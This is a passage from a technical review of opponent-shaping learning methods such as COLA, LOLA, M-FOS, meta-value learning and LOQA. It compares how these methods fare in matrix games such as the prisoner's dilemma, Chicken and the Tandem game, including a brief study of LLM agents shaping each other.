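At $\alpha=1$, LOLA does slightly better in the comparison that isolates consistency, finding a cleaner tit-for-tat than COLA. But COLA's networks fit the consistency equations worse in this game than in any of the others, so its noisier tit-for-tat could come from poor training. No experiment has produced a fully consistent pair at this rate, so we don't know whether one would cooperate better or worse.

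### A later test with two equilibria

Cooijmans and colleagues are among the few later researchers to have run COLA. They wrote their own implementation and ran it on the *Logistic Game*, which Letcher introduced in his thesis.

Each player controls one number. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the numbers from growing forever, player 1's payoff is

$$4\sigma(x)\big(2\sigma(y)-1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and player 2's payoff swaps $x$ and $y$. Player 1 gains from raising $x$ only when $y$ is positive. There are two stable fixed points, near $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-5)$, worth about 3.9 and −0.1 to each player. Both prefer the first, but neither can profitably set out for it alone from the second. Naive learners go to whichever is closer.

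Shaping should help, since each player gains when the other's number rises and can encourage that by raising its own. At the origin, where naive learners don't move, a LOLA player moves $\alpha^2/2$ towards the good point. Cooijmans and colleagues started each method from a grid of positions and recorded the region of starting positions that ended with both numbers positive. LOLA enlarged this region only a little, and a higher rate didn't add much. Second-order LOLA extended it around the edges but was unstable near the origin, and third-order LOLA was much worse than second-order LOLA. COLA improved results significantly both around the edges and near the origin, although it overshot the good point as the rate rose.

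This is better evidence for consistency than the Ultimatum result. The comparison with LOLA covers a range of rates, and the outcome that became more common is better for both players, not just one. The overshoot is to be expected from a rule that keeps shaping at full strength at a fixed point, and the scoring is lenient about it because players who overshoot still finish with positive numbers. The paper presents its results as maps without counts and doesn't report how consistent its networks were. Its single model had to cover every rate from 0 to 10, which is a harder task than Willi and colleagues gave their models.

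### Limits of the experiments

Willi and colleagues generally plot the average payoff over ten runs per method, with a band for the spread. If COLA reached the fair split in all ten Ultimatum runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. They don't say how many runs of the other methods reached the fair split. LOLA's updates in that game point in almost the same direction as COLA's, so the difference in their results may come from a minority of starting points.

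Every game has two players with at most five parameters each. The losses are known exactly, so the experiments don't show how much estimation error COLA can tolerate before its advantage disappears.

All the COLA results are also from self-play, the one setting in which its forecast should be right. Hutter shows that results can depend heavily on the opponent. In the Tandem game, two players using Stable Opponent Shaping do better than two LOLA players, but a LOLA player exploits one using Stable Opponent Shaping. The choice of learning rule is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, with LOLA as the dominant choice. In his version of Chicken, where the maximum score is 40, LOLA players with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 21 against each other. Against LOLA players with a rate of 10, they averaged 39 and their opponents averaged 1.

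In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, SHAPER, a method that learns to shape its opponents from its own history of play, came first of five in a grid game called Coin Game when it faced other methods, but last when it faced copies of itself. COLA could also do better or worse against other methods than against itself.

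## Other ways to drop the naive-learner assumption

Like LOLA, COLA has each player forecast one step of the other's learning and differentiate through it, but it uses a better formula for the step. Other methods drop the naive-learner assumption by changing what a player forecasts, or by letting the player learn from experience how others respond.

### Meta-value learning

As described earlier, even a consistent LOLA player evaluates its loss as if it were standing still itself. Cooijmans and colleagues remove this fault with an objective in which everyone moves. In terms of losses, with $\theta$ for both players' parameters together, it is

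$$\tilde L^i(\theta)=L^i\big(\theta+d(\theta)\big),\qquad d=-\alpha\,\big(\nabla_1\tilde L^1,\;\nabla_2\tilde L^2\big).$$

The new loss $\tilde L$ is the real loss after both players take their next steps, and those steps follow the gradient of $\tilde L$ itself. The equation for $\tilde L$ is implicit because $\tilde L$ appears on both sides.

The Tandem game shows how much the extra correction matters. The paper doesn't do this calculation, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose a joint step turns the sum $s=x+y$ into $vs$ plus a constant, so each rider's step has slope $(v-1)/2$ in $s$. Matching this with the slope of the gradient of $\tilde L^1$ gives $4\alpha v^2+v-1=0$. That gradient is zero at rest, which gives $2vs-(1+v)=0$, or

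$$x+y=\frac{1+v}{2v}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, taking the positive root, riders who account for their own movement stop at 1.153 with an average loss of 0.177. Under the consistent solution that ignores a rider's own movement, they stop at 1.171 with a loss of 0.200. Accounting for their own movement lowers the loss a little, but the riders still leave the line of stable fixed points.

Both versions look only one step ahead. Cooijmans and colleagues go further and add up the payoffs of all later steps. Writing $f_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, which it maximizes, they define the *meta-value*

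$$V_i(\theta)=f_i(\theta)+\gamma V_i(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\big(\nabla_1V_1,\;\nabla_2V_2\big),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. Each player follows the gradient of its own $V$, and $\theta'$ is the point those gradients lead to, so the forecast is right when both players use the method. It also gets the timing right. A player chooses its next parameters, and $V$ values them by how the other will respond one step later, which is when it can respond. (The gradient is still an approximation, since it uses the other player's current parameters instead of its next ones.)

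No formula for $V$ is available, so meta-value learning trains a neural network to estimate it. An inner loop runs a stretch of learning in which players follow the network's gradients. An outer loop then adjusts the network to reduce what reinforcement learning researchers call the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's value at each point and the payoff there plus $\gamma$ times its value at the next point. If the opponent uses some other rule, the inner loop records the opponent's actual moves, and $V$ comes to reflect them. If both players are meta-value learners, they share a network, which avoids the problem of two players settling on different solutions.

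In the Logistic Game, COLA enlarged the set of starting points that lead to the better of two fixed points. Meta-value learning could make that set arbitrarily large. With $\gamma$ above 0.9, players reached the better point from everywhere in the area tested.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. In the experiments the authors multiply the current payoff by $1-\gamma$, which keeps $V$ on the same scale at every discount rate. Applying that version to the Tandem game, we can look for a discounted loss for player 1 of the form $As^2+Bs-2x$ plus a constant. Matching the $s^2$ terms gives

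$$A=(1-\gamma)+\gamma A(1-4\alpha A)^2,$$

and only one solution for $A$ makes the riders converge. They rest where the present cost of pushing equals the discounted gain from the other's retreat, $2(1-\gamma)(s-1)=4\alpha\gamma A$. At $\alpha=0.1$ this gives:

| Discount rate γ | Resting value of x+y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.12 | 6.6 |

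The fixed points in this game form a line, so nothing pulls back a rider that has gained ground. Pushing therefore looks more valuable the longer the horizon, and both riders do it. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like LOLA, doesn't preserve the original game's Nash equilibria.

They also entered it in a tournament of repeated games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the 2018 payoffs, the average rewards per round were as follows (M-FOS is the method of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*):

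| | Own score / naive learner's | Own score / LOLA's | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.36 / −1.38 | – | −1.04 |
| M-FOS | −0.56 / −2.02 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −1.01 |
| Meta-value learning | −0.55 / −2.00 | −1.15 / −1.03 | −1.05 |

Against a naive learner, meta-value learning found *extortion*, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation the other player's best reply but keeps most of the benefit. Against LOLA, meta-value learning did slightly worse than its opponent. It also lost to LOLA in repeated Chicken, scoring −0.23 to LOLA's 0.14, but it averaged −0.08 against itself, while LOLA averaged −1.64 against itself. In repeated Matching Pennies, it won 0.30 a round from LOLA. Its better forecasts therefore gave it no general advantage over LOLA, but they helped it avoid LOLA's worst result in self-play.

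Like COLA, the method takes both players' parameters as input. The paper calls this the main obstacle to using the method with neural network policies.

### Learning as a game over whole policies

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* drops the forecast. It treats learning as a game in which each move is a complete policy for the underlying game. On every turn, the player sees the two policies last used and submits a new one, while the opponent updates its policy by a rule the player doesn't know. The player then receives what it earns when the two new policies play each other. A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the player's moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm trains it to earn as much as possible over 100 turns, without using derivatives of the opponent's update.

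Willi and colleagues call M-FOS consistent because it makes no assumption about the opponent's learning algorithm, though they add that the M-FOS paper doesn't study consistency as such. This property is much weaker than satisfying the consistency equations. M-FOS avoids false forecasts of the opponent's learning by making no forecast, but it isn't guaranteed to respond correctly as the opponent changes. When two M-FOS players train together, their training reduces to independent learning, according to that paper. Each meta-policy improves as if the other were a fixed part of the environment, although both are changing, so the naive learner's mistake recurs between the meta-policies.

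The paper handles the resulting instability with a training schedule in which M-FOS players first meet only naive learners, then meet each other more and more often. After training, pairs of M-FOS players averaged −1.01 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and mostly played tit-for-tat.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51, while its opponent scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it would get from constant mutual defection. M-FOS did this by switching between extortion and defection faster than a gradient learner could adjust. LOLA scored −1.30 in the same test, even though it had an exact model of the naive learner's next step. Looking many steps ahead evidently mattered more in this test than knowing the opponent's update rule.

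M-FOS's win over LOLA, mentioned earlier, is less well supported. The main table gives −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA, but an appendix shows that this result came from the genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS. The reinforcement-learning version scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, close to what Cooijmans and colleagues later found. In repeated Chicken, LOLA won by 0.87 to −0.94, because after a single update it drives straight and M-FOS has to swerve. M-FOS won only when it could also choose its opening policy.

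Cooijmans and colleagues object that M-FOS learns to act rather than to learn. Its meta-policy can jump from any policy to any other, so the sequence of policies needn't look like gradual improvement. This doesn't matter if the goal is a strong player, but it makes M-FOS a poor guide to what happens when two gradual learners anticipate each other. The freedom to jump seems to add little in the prisoner's dilemma, where meta-value learning takes only gradient steps and does just as well against a naive learner.

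*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Meta-MAPG, which keeps LOLA's naive forecast of the other player but no longer treats the player itself as fixed. It optimizes the player's starting policy to do well over a chain of later updates, assuming that all players take plain gradient steps. The gradient has three parts: the effect of the starting policy on the first games, its effect on the player's own later policies, and its effect on the other player's later policies. The last part is closely related to LOLA's shaping term.

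In tests on the prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG earned a total reward of 13.8 over the chain of updates, compared with 6.1 for an older method without the third part. It cooperated at first, then took advantage of a partner who was becoming more cooperative. The partner really was a gradient learner, so these tests don't show what happens when the forecast is wrong.

Cooijmans and colleagues call Meta-MAPG inconsistent for the same reason as LOLA, but I think that needs a qualification. Once a Meta-MAPG player has chosen a starting policy, it follows the plain gradient, so two such players would correctly forecast the form of each other's later steps. But neither anticipates the other's choice of starting policy, and all the shaping happens in that choice.

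### Why shapers cooperate, and why they need other company

None of this explains why two players who each try to manipulate the other should end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A shaper trained against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting. When two such extortioners then train against each other, each gets more reward by giving in than by holding out, so both become cooperative.

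A group that mixed naive learners with shapers learned to cooperate, but a group of only shapers couldn't escape mutual defection. Shapers in the second group can't observe another player learning in response to their actions, so they have no evidence that punishing defection would benefit them.

The same account explains why LOLA succeeds even though its forecast of the opponent is false. A LOLA player simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current parameters. If the simulation runs for only a few steps, the simulated learner stays close to the real opponent, so the LOLA player shapes a learner while also responding to another shaper. If it runs for many steps, the simulated learner drifts away from the real opponent and only the incentive to extort remains. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated steps, cooperation broke down. A policy trained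 with 20 steps extorted a fresh naive learner, so the low scores came from mutual extortion, not unconditional defection. Adding the plain gradient against the real opponent raised the scores again.

This is the best explanation I know of for why LOLA does well in self-play. LOLA is wrong about the opponent's learning rule but right about its current policy, which matters more over a short look-ahead. But the evidence comes from one game, and earlier results suggest that the look-ahead rate also has a lower limit, since LOLA players also defect when it is too small for shaping to have much effect.

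For larger problems, Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule called COALA-PG. It trains a network whose memory spans several games in a row, with naive co-players updating between games. The rule doesn't require the co-player's parameters or learning algorithm, and the network isn't told whether it is facing a naive learner or another shaper. After training in a mixed group, COALA-PG players extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same kind of network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the M-FOS rule giving too much weight to rewards in the current game and too little to the co-player's later behaviour.

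### In-context inference

COALA-PG still needs a population with two kinds of learner, one updating faster than the other. Weis and colleagues removed that distinction in February 2026. Their players are small recurrent networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network plays half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, which is defined by five probabilities of cooperating. The network has to infer which kind of opponent it faces from the play alone.

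The experiment used two training methods, a standard one called advantage actor-critic and a new one in which the network also predicts the course of the game. With both, the learners learned to cooperate with each other across ten runs. Neither method contains a formula for how the opponent learns.

Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection. One removed the random strategies, so that learners met only each other. The other gave each learner, at the start of a game, its opponent's probabilities if the opponent played a fixed strategy, or a flag if it was another learner. In the second case, as with the consistent duopolists, more accurate information about opponents did not lead to cooperation, and the players did worse than without it.

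Weis and colleagues explain both failures by a chain of steps, and they tested each step separately:

1. Playing against many unknown strategies teaches a network to identify its opponent and adapt within a single game. This is *in-context learning*, because the network's weights don't change.
2. A player that adapts can be extorted. When they froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to push it into unfair cooperation.
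3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and training then reinforced the change.

Adapting within a game thus serves the same purpose as naive learners in COALA-PG. The later steps depend on this ability, but training gives a network no incentive to develop it without the random strategies or when the opponent's identity is given.

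The third step is the least secure. With the actor-critic method, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into defection. The naive-learner assumption is not explicitly coded, but something like it remains in the training, because an actor-critic learner adjusts its weights as if the other learner's weights were part of a fixed environment. The choice of opponents now replaces LOLA's explicit forecast.

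### Agents that predict themselves

The predictive method in that experiment is a practical approximation of a theory from a few months earlier. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the regress in which I predict you while you predict me predicting you, and so on. Its agents assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses about the world and update those probabilities as they observe more. If the true hypothesis is on the list, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agents' predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents keep changing as they learn.

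It is difficult to ensure that each agent's list of hypotheses includes the other agent's actual policy. An agent's best policy depends on which hypotheses it considers, and that policy may be missing from the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Higher-order LOLA has the same problem, since each correction to an agent changes what its opponent has to predict.

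Meulemans and colleagues avoid the endless corrections by looking for a list of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it. They prove that there is such a list that covers every computable world and favours simple ones, and they call the resulting predictor the Reflective Universal Inductor. COLA similarly replaces an infinite sequence with an object that maps to itself, but its object is a pair of update functions rather than a list of hypotheses.

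With a consistent pair of update functions, each player correctly predicts the other's response at every point, including points the players never visit. The theorem, by contrast, guarantees correct predictions only about what actually happens. An agent's beliefs about moves it never tries can stay wrong, and an agent that tries to shape others depends on those beliefs.

These agents are also *embedded*, meaning that each hypothesis describes a world that includes the agent itself. They predict their own actions along with everyone else's, and can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it expects the copy to choose the same way, whereas a player following standard game theory would defect.

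Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. So, like consistent LOLA players, agents who predict each other accurately need not end up at a Nash equilibrium. The theory describes idealized agents and gives no practical way to compute their predictions exactly.

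### Modelling choices instead of updates

A player can also avoid forecasting the opponent's updates by assuming a rule for how the opponent chooses its actions. In *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), each player assumes that the other picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, meaning the total reward the other can expect after taking it. A player's own policy affects those values. For example, a player who responds to defection by defecting lowers the value of defection to the other player. The player can therefore differentiate through the assumed choice probabilities without simulating a learning step.

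This assumption doesn't require the other player to be naive. It is still an approximation when the other player is also a shaper, because a shaper's policy comes from its own training and may not match the formula. In practice, LOQA players learned something close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In Coin Game, they averaged 0.3 against each other, compared with 0.35 for players that always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 against an opponent that always defected.

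*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces the idea to a simpler rule. The paper assumes that the opponent tries to maximize its own return and chooses actions as in LOQA. A player then becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the opponent if their past interaction has gone well for the player, and less likely if it has gone badly. The paper also shows that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions.

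They also prove that the extra term in their rule is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it never pushes players away from one. Consistent LOLA lacks that property, as the Tandem game shows. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so players who start exactly there get no push towards cooperation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) applies the approach of M-FOS to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives Gemma 2, a small model, a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. The shaper plays five 20-round games in a row and updates its weights only at the end, while its opponent, another copy of the model, updates after every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection, but a shaper could steer a naive learner into an outcome that the shaper could exploit. The opponent in these competitive tests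 was a naive learner by design, so the tests don't cover the case in which LOLA's forecast fails.
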